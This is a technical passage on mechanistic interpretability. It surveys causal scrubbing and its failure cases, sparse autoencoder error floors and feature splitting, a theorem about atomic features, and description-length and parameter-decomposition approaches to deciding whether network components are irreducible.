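where x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero. If the task is to report x₁² + x₂², the cross term 2x₁x₂ is interference. We can take it from another input without changing the mean squared error, so an explanation with two separate terms scores 100%. Now suppose both variables are 1 or −1 and the task is to compute their parity. The squares are always 1, so all the information is in the cross term, and scrambling it brings the score down to 0%.

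The neuron's output contains the same cross term in both cases, so a test for interaction effects on that output would detect an interaction each time. Scrubbing also shows whether performance depends on the cross term, which makes it a useful test for joint computation, provided someone has specified the right terms to scramble.

### Ways for a wrong hypothesis to pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps. Even a strong correlation between features can hide a mistake in the hypothesis. For the parenthesis network, the researchers' first hypothesis about the heads' roles left out the check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis, but it still scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but one could not tell from the 88% alone that a feature was missing. Distinguishing the two features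 requires inputs on which they differ, and causal scrubbing can only use inputs in the dataset.

Scrambling can also make some errors larger and others smaller, leaving the average unchanged. Suppose a network adds four numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. Testing the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter means scrambling that number. The error is then 2 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time, and 4 a quarter of the time. The mean absolute error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

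With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and reveal the mistake. Comparing the losses on individual inputs or comparing the outputs directly would also reveal it. The researchers who developed the method still preferred average performance because they wanted to explain it. If the test required the outputs to match, they would also have to explain the network's random errors.

A hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out parts that lower performance. Some heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit favour the wrong name. They may be useful on other text, where copying a name would be a mistake, but they only lower performance on this task. Suppose the name mover heads add 3 to the margin between the right and wrong names, the harmful heads subtract 1, and an unknown mechanism adds 1. The intact network has a margin of 3. A hypothesis that includes only the name movers also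 gives 3 and passes, even though it omits the other two mechanisms.

Scrambling can also reduce noise. If two parts add the same random 1 or −1 to an answer, they contribute 4 to the mean squared error. If the procedure takes each part's activation from a separate input, the two values cancel half the time and the contribution falls to 2. A hypothesis that ignores the correlation therefore makes the network look better than it is.

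Scrubbing under a false hypothesis can even raise a network's score by bringing in right answers. Suppose a network is asked to guess a bit that its input gives no information about. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it declines to answer and gets 0. Easy and hard rounds are equally common, so it averages 0.25 points. Now suppose we test the false hypothesis that its output in hard rounds represents the right answer. Half the time, scrubbing a hard round replaces its output with one from an easy round in which the network happened to guess the bit that is correct in the hard round. The average rises to about 2.6 points. A score this far above the intact network's would show that the hypothesis is false, but a smaller gain could hide the loss from a mechanism that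 the hypothesis leaves out.

Causal scrubbing also has trouble with continuous variables. It only permits swaps between inputs with exactly equal values, so two temperatures that differ by a hundredth of a degree can't be swapped. If no other input has the same value, the claim goes untested. Redwood Research concedes that it is inconsistent to demand exact equality in the swaps while accepting hypotheses that score less than 100%. Its researchers experimented with making some swaps more likely than others, but had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

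They also used a simpler method to test the proportion of opening parentheses. They predicted the first-layer head's output from the proportion, using a single direction, and added the prediction error from other inputs. The loss barely changed, so the count check seems to use only one number from this head's output, its component along that direction. This is a simple variable by the standards of earlier tests.

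Redwood's researchers proposed a more general remedy, an adversarial version of the test in which an opponent may add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes its score the most. The opponent could bring back the harmful heads, or require two noisy parts to take their activations from the same input.

The depth check shows why this might be needed. An early version of the hypothesis scored 77%. The researchers then made it more specific by splitting what the head reads at each position into several terms and drawing these from separate inputs. The score rose to 84%, but they didn't trust the improvement, because mixing the terms had diluted signs of imbalance that the hypothesis failed to explain. An opponent could insist on keeping the terms together, which would return the score to 77%.

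The adversarial test wouldn't help with the network that adds four numbers. Whatever detail an opponent adds about the last number, the swaps raise and lower it equally often, so the mean absolute error stays at 2. The researchers also had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. This is a serious gap for a test of irreducibility, because the division that disproves irreducibility may be unlike any already tried.

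### Disagreement over the numbers

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, commented on Redwood Research's post that the biggest regret was thinking the scores were easy to interpret. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," Shlegeris wrote. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but Shlegeris couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant that the explanations were mostly right or nearly useless. Shlegeris suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging the explanations by what they make possible, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

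In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one, but saw the main contribution as a negative result. The low scores had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Variengien, who had helped discover GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, tested it by scrambling the attention heads outside the circuit, using sentences with the same template but random names, and leaving the feed-forward layers intact on every path. Shlegeris called the results mediocre.

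Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models, and that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. A third worried that it set too high a standard for what counts as a circuit. One author answered elsewhere that the swaps a true explanation permits should be harmless, so a failed test needs to be accounted for.

Both positions are reasonable if "circuit" can mean either the main contributors to a behaviour or everything that affects it. But in tests for irreducibility, a stricter threshold makes finer hypotheses fail more often, so the network seems more indivisible. Researchers should therefore hold coarse and fine hypotheses to the same threshold and report how far each falls short.

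### What to put in place of a part

The result also depends on what replaces an activation that supposedly doesn't matter. Redwood Research argues for using the activation's value on a random input. The test is usually meant to check whether the activation carries no information relevant to the task, and a value from a random input removes that information while keeping the activation's usual range and variation. Setting the activation to zero or to its mean tests a slightly different network.

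For example, suppose a part randomly adds 1 or −1 to a predicted number, independently of everything else. This adds 1 to the mean squared error. Replacing the part's output with its mean, which is zero, removes that error, so the remaining circuit does better than the full network. Replacing it with a random draw from the part's own outputs leaves the average error unchanged.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) says causal scrubbing made random replacement a common alternative to the mean.

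The choice of replacement activations can determine whether a circuit works at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by replacing every activation outside them with its value on a corrupted prompt. When those activations were set to their means instead, circuits for one task scored 0.00 in two language models but 0.92 in a third. Papers like this one use the swap between inputs, but not the recursive procedure that tests what each part inside the circuit represents.

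Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to that standard, but their circuits fell short of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, down to about one non-zero weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task when everything else was fixed at its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

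Gao and colleagues divide causal scrubbing into two requirements. Values that mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and performance must hold when irrelevant nodes are set to any value they normally take. Their models met the first requirement on some tasks but not on others. In early experiments, the second requirement, even on its own, was much harder to meet than the one mean ablation imposes.

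They defend mean ablation as an acceptable compromise. Moving a network away from its usual activations should hurt it more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The noise example shows exceptions are possible. They also checked that removing the circuit itself ruined performance on the task.

Gao and colleagues' objection to patching between paired prompts is more convincing. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. They still conclude that full confidence in their circuits will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

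Their results also suggest why values with the same label may not be interchangeable. To test whether nodes could be treated as on or off, they replaced each node's activation with one of two values. This often worked, but some nodes seemed to need more. One had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The activations of others grew steadily through the text. If a hypothesis labels such a node only as "on" or "off", it permits swaps between "on" values that affect later steps differently. It will then fail even if the node represents a single number and the computation never combines that number with anything else.

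One of these circuits also passed the kind of practical test that Shlegeris had proposed. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As expected, the full network failed to close long nested lists correctly, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

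## Do the parts break up further when the decomposition grows?

Causal scrubbing can only test parts that someone has proposed. An SAE learns its parts during training, and a researcher who wants finer ones can retrain it with a larger dictionary, then check how much error remains and whether the old latents persist. Whatever stays in the error, or persists through every enlargement, is not necessarily indivisible.

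### Error that stops shrinking

In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of a GPT-4-series model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write the resulting law as

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k),

where L is the reconstruction error, n is the number of latents and k is the number active at once. The first term is a power law that shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on n, and Zaher and colleagues call it the irreducible floor. The OpenAI researchers suspected that it came from something denser than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise. But Gaussian noise can always be split into independent coordinates, so "irreducible" here means only that the error stays, not that its contents have no parts.

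Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the SAE's error, which for an activation x is x minus the SAE's reconstruction. They fitted a linear map that predicts this error from x, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. Missing features would produce this pattern, because projecting x onto a direction can recover a feature that has that direction to itself. The nonlinear error is the variance that remained unexplained after they added the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction.

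In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, they compared SAEs of increasing size with about 60 active latents each. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, while the total error fell towards a higher constant. If these trends continue, the total has three parts:

- absent features, the part above the fitted constant, which shrinks as the SAE learns more features;
- linear error, the gap between the fitted constant and the nonlinear error;
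- nonlinear error, which stays roughly the same at every size.

In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although there were few SAEs to compare.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors from one SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left only slightly more variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the linear error), and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Both kinds of error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error also matters to the model's performance.

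Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE rather than the network. Engels and colleagues simulated activations with known amounts of dense noise and known errors in the SAE's reconstruction. The estimate based on nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the SAE's errors and only 0.14 with the dense noise. They built the simulation from the features of a real SAE, and a version built from random directions did not behave as expected.

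If these errors arise because the SAE's encoder computes the wrong activations, better activations should remove them. Engels and colleagues tested this with inference-time optimisation, which keeps the learned directions but replaces the encoder with a separate search for activations on each input, with the same number active. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. So the encoder is probably not the main cause, unless the search has the same flaws. The learned directions could still be wrong, since the search did not change them. Outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so at least that much is a linear function of features found elsewhere.

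### Why a floor does not show indivisibility

Whether an SAE's error is linear or nonlinear does not correspond to whether the features involved are reducible or irreducible. Suppose an SAE has no latents for a plane that contains a circle, and nothing else uses that plane. A projection recovers the missing circle, so the error is linear, even though no rotation can divide the circle. If a feature is instead a single number and its latent switches on only above a threshold, the latent captures large values and misses small ones. The error is then nonlinear, even though the feature has no parts.

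Zaher and colleagues suggest that the floor comes from using flat pieces to approximate curved data. They fitted scaling laws to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew. They then trained SAEs on 150 synthetic curved surfaces, where the number of dimensions governed how quickly error fell and the curvature governed how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Only six Gemma layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a floor, but these floors followed the same pattern.

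However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that curvature alone does not establish that the error has a floor above zero, and that a fitted constant is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. For example, suppose the points of a circle are evenly spread and the dictionary has n evenly spaced directions, only one of which may be active at a time. The best latent leaves 18% of the squared length unexplained on average when n is 4, 5% when n is 8, and 1.3% when n is 16. Each doubling of n cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error approaches zero. If two latents may be active, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly, even though the circle is indivisible under rotation.

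What happens to the latents as the dictionary grows depends on how many are active at once. If only one is active at a time, each covers a shorter arc as the dictionary grows, so the circle seems to keep splitting. The same three latents are enough to cover the circle at any dictionary size if two are active. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix these solutions, with some latents spanning a whole curve and others covering stretches of it.

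An SAE that uses more and more latents to cover a common curve can also leave ordinary features in its reconstruction error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that dozens of latents kept reducing the training loss. They then modelled how an SAE with N latents should distribute them among features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and the loss on a feature with m latents falls as m^(−b). If b is less than a, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), so the number found per latent falls towards zero. In a simulation with one common curve and many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

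Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Extra latents soon stopped helping when they let the distance from the centre vary. Real features may vary in the same way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives another reason to expect simple features in the error. Even an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while the dictionary's latents are inactive.

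### Latents that divide again

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether enlarging the dictionary ever leads to a final list of parts. They compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They called a latent in a larger SAE novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in a smaller one (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that the smallest SAE lacked.

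Other latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. For example, inputs might show shapes in three colours and three forms. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each form, with two active on each input. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input. The penalty on active latents favours the larger set, although colour and form are the simpler parts. A larger SAE can therefore combine parts that a smaller one had separated.

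To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, which they call meta-latents, and used about four for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

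The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so they missed nearly half of what distinguishes the original latents. The network also may not use a shared component as a separate part. Prieto and colleagues found that a network may give related words overlapping directions just to save capacity. If scientists' names overlap for this reason, a second SAE could find a "scientist" component in features that the network treats as separate. Testing this would require changing that component in the network and checking whether only the expected part of the network's behaviour changed.

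### A theorem about atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that language models do have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. Their uniqueness theorem starts from these assumptions:

- Every activation is exactly Az, where the columns of A are the directions of M atoms and z contains their activations. These are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero at once.
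- For some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Two different sets of activations with at most K non-zero entries therefore never give the same result.
- For every set of K atoms, the activations that occur when no other atom is active do not all lie in finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions. Peng and colleagues call this richness.

They compare A with any other exact dictionary that meets the second condition for its own number of active latents. If the other dictionary has M directions and uses at most K at once, it must be A with its entries in a different order. Every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K active latents, and one with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem does not rule out a dictionary with more than M directions that uses K or more at once.

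The proof for dictionaries of equal size is easiest to follow when K is 2. Atoms 1 and 2 span a plane. The other dictionary must cover all the points that occur in this plane with finitely many pairs of its directions. Richness means that one of those pairs must span the whole plane. The same holds for atoms 1 and 3. The two planes meet along the direction of atom 1. The two matching pairs in the other dictionary must therefore share a direction, which lies along that line, so it is atom 1. Repeating this for each atom identifies them all.

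Suppose "blue" and "square" are each either off or at full strength. The pair then produces only one point when both are active. This point lies on a line, so richness fails, and a single "blue square" latent represents it exactly. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, no single direction could represent all their combinations. The theorem therefore does not contradict the findings of Leask and colleagues, because its richness condition excludes the case in which composite latents work perfectly.

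A continuous circle centred at zero breaks the second assumption, because for every point v on the circle, −v is also on it. If Az₁ = v and Az₂ = −v, then A(z₁ + z₂) = 0. But z₁ + z₂ is non-zero, with no negative entries and at most 2K non-zero entries, so under the assumption A(z₁ + z₂) must have positive length. A single pair of opposite points is enough to cause this contradiction.

Moving the circle away from zero along a third direction avoids this problem, but then the dictionary need not be unique. Three directions can form a cone that encloses the circle, so that every point on it is a sum of positive amounts of all three. Rotating the three directions together about the circle's axis gives another dictionary that works equally well. Richness fails here because the three latents are always active together, and the theorem also requires inputs where one is active without the others.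 The theorem therefore cannot show that a circle divides into atoms.

Peng and colleagues argue that curved structure is compatible with atoms. They took embeddings of all 366 dates in a leap year and kept only the activations of twelve month-related latents, ignoring the latents' directions. These activations reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates, and the activations of eight latents did the same for colours. But latents that each cover a stretch of one curve would give the same result, so this does not show that the months are separate atoms.

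### Latents that survive

A second theorem gives the theory testable consequences. It shows that, under further assumptions about the data, a nearly optimal dictionary with m latents approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. This guarantee is weak. For example, if the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of m.

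To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents persisted for one model and 69.4% for the other. That is far more than we would expect if larger SAEs split every latent.

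However, the cutoff of 0.7 is lenient. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and contribute equally to "blue square", the composite has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so "blue" could count as surviving when only "blue square" remains. Leask and colleagues used the same cutoff for GPT-2, so the same pair of latents could count as evidence for either side. Matching latents by when they are active is more reliable here. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common and independent, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. Peng and colleagues still found that 59.7% and 66.4% of the latents persisted with a cutoff of 0.7 on this correlation.

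A latent may also disappear for reasons unrelated to splitting. In the first model, 48.5% of latents persisted from the SAE of size 32,768, but only 54.5% had a match in another SAE of the same size trained with a different random seed. Neurons avoid this problem because the network fixes their number, but Leask and colleagues note that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The 2026 results from Cammarata and from Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic suggest that this is less common than researchers assumed, though a neuron that responds to only one concept may still have parts.

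### Features that vanish and return

Researchers often describe splitting in terms of parents and children, such as a latent for "animal" and one for "dog". A common rule treats one latent as the child of another if the first is almost never active without the second. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can link unrelated latents. One latent, active on about 20% of tokens, had no clear meaning but counted as the parent of many others. A latent for political parties counted as the child of one for times and dates. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a separately estimated direction for the child's concept.

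In one test, Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by using spelling. Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so the parent and its children are known in advance. For each SAE, they chose the latent that best detected words beginning with "a". The table shows how often that latent was active on test words with each two-letter beginning.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
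|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the parent latent. In the largest SAE, the parent reappeared alongside them. Someone who compared only the two smaller SAEs would have concluded that the parent had split permanently.

The two smaller SAEs could have only 32 active latents per input, while the largest could have 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the parent no longer disappeared. This suggests that the limit on active latents caused much of the splitting.

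They explain the pattern with a feature for pets and two more for cats and dogs. With one latent, the best choice is mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in. With two, the SAE can learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but it then needs two active latents for each animal instead of one. Both larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. The choice depends on how one weighs an extra dictionary entry against an extra active latent.

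## Is a joint description shorter than separate ones?

Description length puts an extra dictionary entry and an extra active latent in the same unit, bits. Imagine a sender who has to transmit a set of activations to a receiver. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model of the data, then whatever the receiver still needs to rebuild the data from that model. The description length is the total:

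L = L(model) + L(data given the model).

For an SAE, the model is the decoder, and the second part of the description is the list of latent activations on each token. An extra dictionary entry adds bits once, while an extra active latent adds bits on every token where it is active. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model has the shortest total description length. This suggests testing for irreducibility by treating two components as one unit if coding them together takes fewer bits than coding them separately.

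### Mutual information as wasted bits

The best code for a known distribution gives an outcome with probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. Its average length is about the entropy, and no code can have a shorter average. If a sender uses one such code for a and another for b, each pair costs H(a) + H(b) bits on average. A single code for the pairs costs H(a, b). The difference is the mutual information:

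H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b) = I(a; b).

The separability index is therefore the smallest number of extra bits, over all rotations, that separate codes for the two coordinates use compared with a joint code. For the ideal weekday circle, the best rotation gives one coordinate an entropy of 1.95 bits and the other 2.81 bits, so separate codes use 4.76 bits per weekday. A single code for the day uses 2.81 bits, so the index is 1.95 bits.

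Coding the entries of a one-hot code for the same seven days separately also wastes bits. Each entry is on for one day in seven and has an entropy of 0.59 bits, so all seven take 4.14 bits. Engels and colleagues count a one-hot code as reducible because its parts are never active together, but by description length those parts should be described jointly, because if one is on, the others must be off.

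The test also requires that the code for the second variable not depend on the value of the first. For any two variables, H(a) + H(b given a) = H(a, b), so if the second code could depend on the first value, separate descriptions would never need more bits than a joint one. In the weekday example, one coordinate already identifies the day, so the other would need no additional bits.

Even when a joint code is shorter than separate codes, the cause may be redundancy. Two copies of a random bit take 2 bits to encode separately and 1 bit together. The two input bits of a parity problem take 2 bits either way, so the test detects no joint structure in them. If we add the output as a third variable, separate codes take 3 bits and a joint code takes 2. The joint code therefore saves one bit in each case, although only the parity problem cannot be divided into separate parts.

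### The price of an active latent

Suppose a latent is active on a share p of tokens and its value takes b bits. For each token, the sender states whether the latent is active, which takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, and adds the value if it is. The average total is H(p) + pb bits per token, or H(p) + 8p for 8-bit values.

| Share of tokens | Active or not | Value | Total bits per token |
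|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

An always-active latent takes about as many bits to describe as 50 latents that are each active on 1% of tokens, but that does not make it indivisible. For example, a plane that holds two independent 4-bit numbers takes 8 bits per token whether the sender codes the numbers separately or together. Testing whether a representation can be split requires comparing the description length of the whole with that of its proposed parts.

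We can make that comparison for a single number that is always active and takes 256 equally likely values, so it needs 8 bits per token. If a dictionary replaces it with 16 latents, each covering 16 neighbouring values, then each latent is active on one token in 16, and its value takes 4 bits when it is active. Separate codes for the 16 latents need 9.40 bits per token in total. With 256 latents, one for each value, they need 9.44 bits. Separate codes are longer because they encode each latent as if it were independent of the others, even though exactly one is active on each token. A joint code for the 16 latents would use 4 bits to identify the active latent and 4 for its value, or 8 in total.

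Each of these descriptions has exactly one active latent per token, so counting active latents would not distinguish them. The single number has a shorter description length, and the 16 latents also need 16 entries in the decoder.

### Strokes, points and whole digits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between SAEs. They argue that an explanation is interpretable only if one can understand each latent without knowing about the others. They therefore code each latent separately and add up the entropies, so their measure includes any bits that a joint code would save.

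Their rough formula for the number of bits per token is L₀ × (B + log₂ D), where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per value and D is the dictionary size. A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per value, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

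At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the index. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits, still longer than the SAE's code.

These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which are negligible per token when a fixed dictionary serves a large dataset but matter when the dictionary grows with the data. If a dictionary stored the activations of a billion tokens, an index would take only 30 bits, but each entry would take as many bits as the activation it stored. In the public SAE, a new entry takes 5,376 bits at the same precision, and each active latent takes about 21.6 bits. A new entry therefore shortens the total description once it has saved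 one active latent on each of about 250 tokens.

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents, and compared only those that reached the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. They rounded the active values to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then added up the entropies of the individual latents.

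Small dictionaries needed many active latents to reach the required error. Their latents looked like points or short fragments, and most of the bits encoded the latents' values. Large dictionaries needed few active latents, which looked like whole digits from the dataset, but identifying which ones were active took more bits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest code, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by eye.

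Description length also gives a rule for when to give a combination such as "blue square" its own latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" are binary features, each on for 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has one latent for blue squares, one for other blue things and one for other squares, so no two are ever on together. The table gives the description length under each dictionary, in bits per input.

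| Inputs that are both blue and square | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-latent dictionary always scores better under a sparsity penalty, but it gives a shorter description only if blue and square occur together often enough, which in this case means a correlation above about 0.16. Description length is a better criterion than sparsity, but its result depends on the share of blue squares in the data.

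### Mechanisms as parts of the weights

To apply description length to computations, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for component vectors that meet three conditions:

- faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights;
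- minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input;
- simplicity: each component has as low a rank as possible, added up over the network's weight matrices.

A rank-one matrix reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. If a set of components meets all three conditions, the researchers call its members the network's mechanisms.

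Components can add up to the network's weights without reflecting how the network works. For example, someone could make up one component for each training input that gives the right output on that input, then add a last component that makes the sum equal the original weights. The result would be a lookup table. To rule this out, the researchers require that the output stay the same when the components the network does not need on an input are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

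The same requirement separates copies from parity. The network needs only one of two copies of a bit, but computing parity requires both bits. Two components that cancel each other are also both needed, because removing only one would change the output.

Trying every combination would take far too long, so each method approximates the requirement. Braun and colleagues estimate each component's effect from gradients, keep the components with the largest estimates, and train them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) starts from rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. A trained function predicts how much the network needs each piece on each input, as a number g from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, and trains the pieces so that the output stays the same. A penalty pushes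 g down, so a piece gets a high g only if weakening it changes the output.

Random removals can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add an adversary that searches for the most damaging ones. The adversary cannot tailor its removals to each input. In the evaluation, it must use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. Many unneeded pieces each add a little noise, and if the adversary could choose separately for each input, it could keep only the pieces whose noise pushes the output in the same direction.

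### When pieces count as one mechanism

In the ideal version of the objective that Braun and colleagues set out, each component the network needs on an input costs

log₂ C + αr bits,

where C is the number of components, r is the component's total rank and α is the number of bits spent on each rank. The first term pays for naming the component. If the network always needs two rank-one pieces together, they cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components and log₂ C + 2α as one. Merging them saves the cost of one name.

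If the network sometimes needs only one of the pieces, merging has a price, because the sender has to describe the other piece as well. Suppose the network needs the two pieces equally often, and that whenever it needs one, it needs the other with probability q. Merging then shortens the code if

q log₂ C > 2(1 − q)α.

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the same threshold. With 10,000 components, a name costs about 13.3 bits, and the pieces have to be needed together at least this often:

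| Bits per rank (α) | Smallest q for merging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 32 | 83% |
| 100 | 94% |

The three methods apply this idea differently. Braun and colleagues allow a component to have any rank and train it with smooth substitutes for the two quantities being minimized, so grouping happens during training. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey leave it to the researcher to notice which rank-one pieces are active together. The adversarial method uses an explicit algorithm that starts with each piece in its own group, merges groups two at a time until one is left, and then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the code.

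In every case, grouping depends on when the network needs the pieces, not on whether their effects are additive. The toy models show how much this distinction matters.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

The first toy model compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and rebuilds it. The expected mechanisms are the columns of its weight matrix, one for each feature. Braun and colleagues tested one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 in 10. The components they found pointed in almost the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were about 11% and 7% too short. The stochastic method got the directions right to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%.

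In another model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, each of the form x + max(0, x) for a different input x. Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each function. A researcher could not have found these components by removing whole neurons, because each function uses several neurons and shares them with other functions.

For the weights leading out of the neurons, the attribution-based method produced about 100 components, roughly one for each function. The stochastic method instead produced 50 rank-one pieces, and the network needed many of them even when only one input was active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret these pieces as a single mechanism of rank 50. They attribute the earlier attribution-based result to a poor choice of how many components to keep on each input.

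Even if they are right about how the network uses these weights, there is another sense in which this mechanism is easy to split. The output matrix is linear, so its output is a sum of 50 contributions, one from each neuron. An ablation test on that output would find no interaction between them.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the first toy model. In the two-dimensional version, their method found two rank-one pieces for this matrix. Both are necessary on almost every input, so the merging rule would combine them into one mechanism, even though they compute nothing together. An identity matrix copies each coordinate without using the other, and one can split it along any pair of perpendicular axes.

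### A small language model

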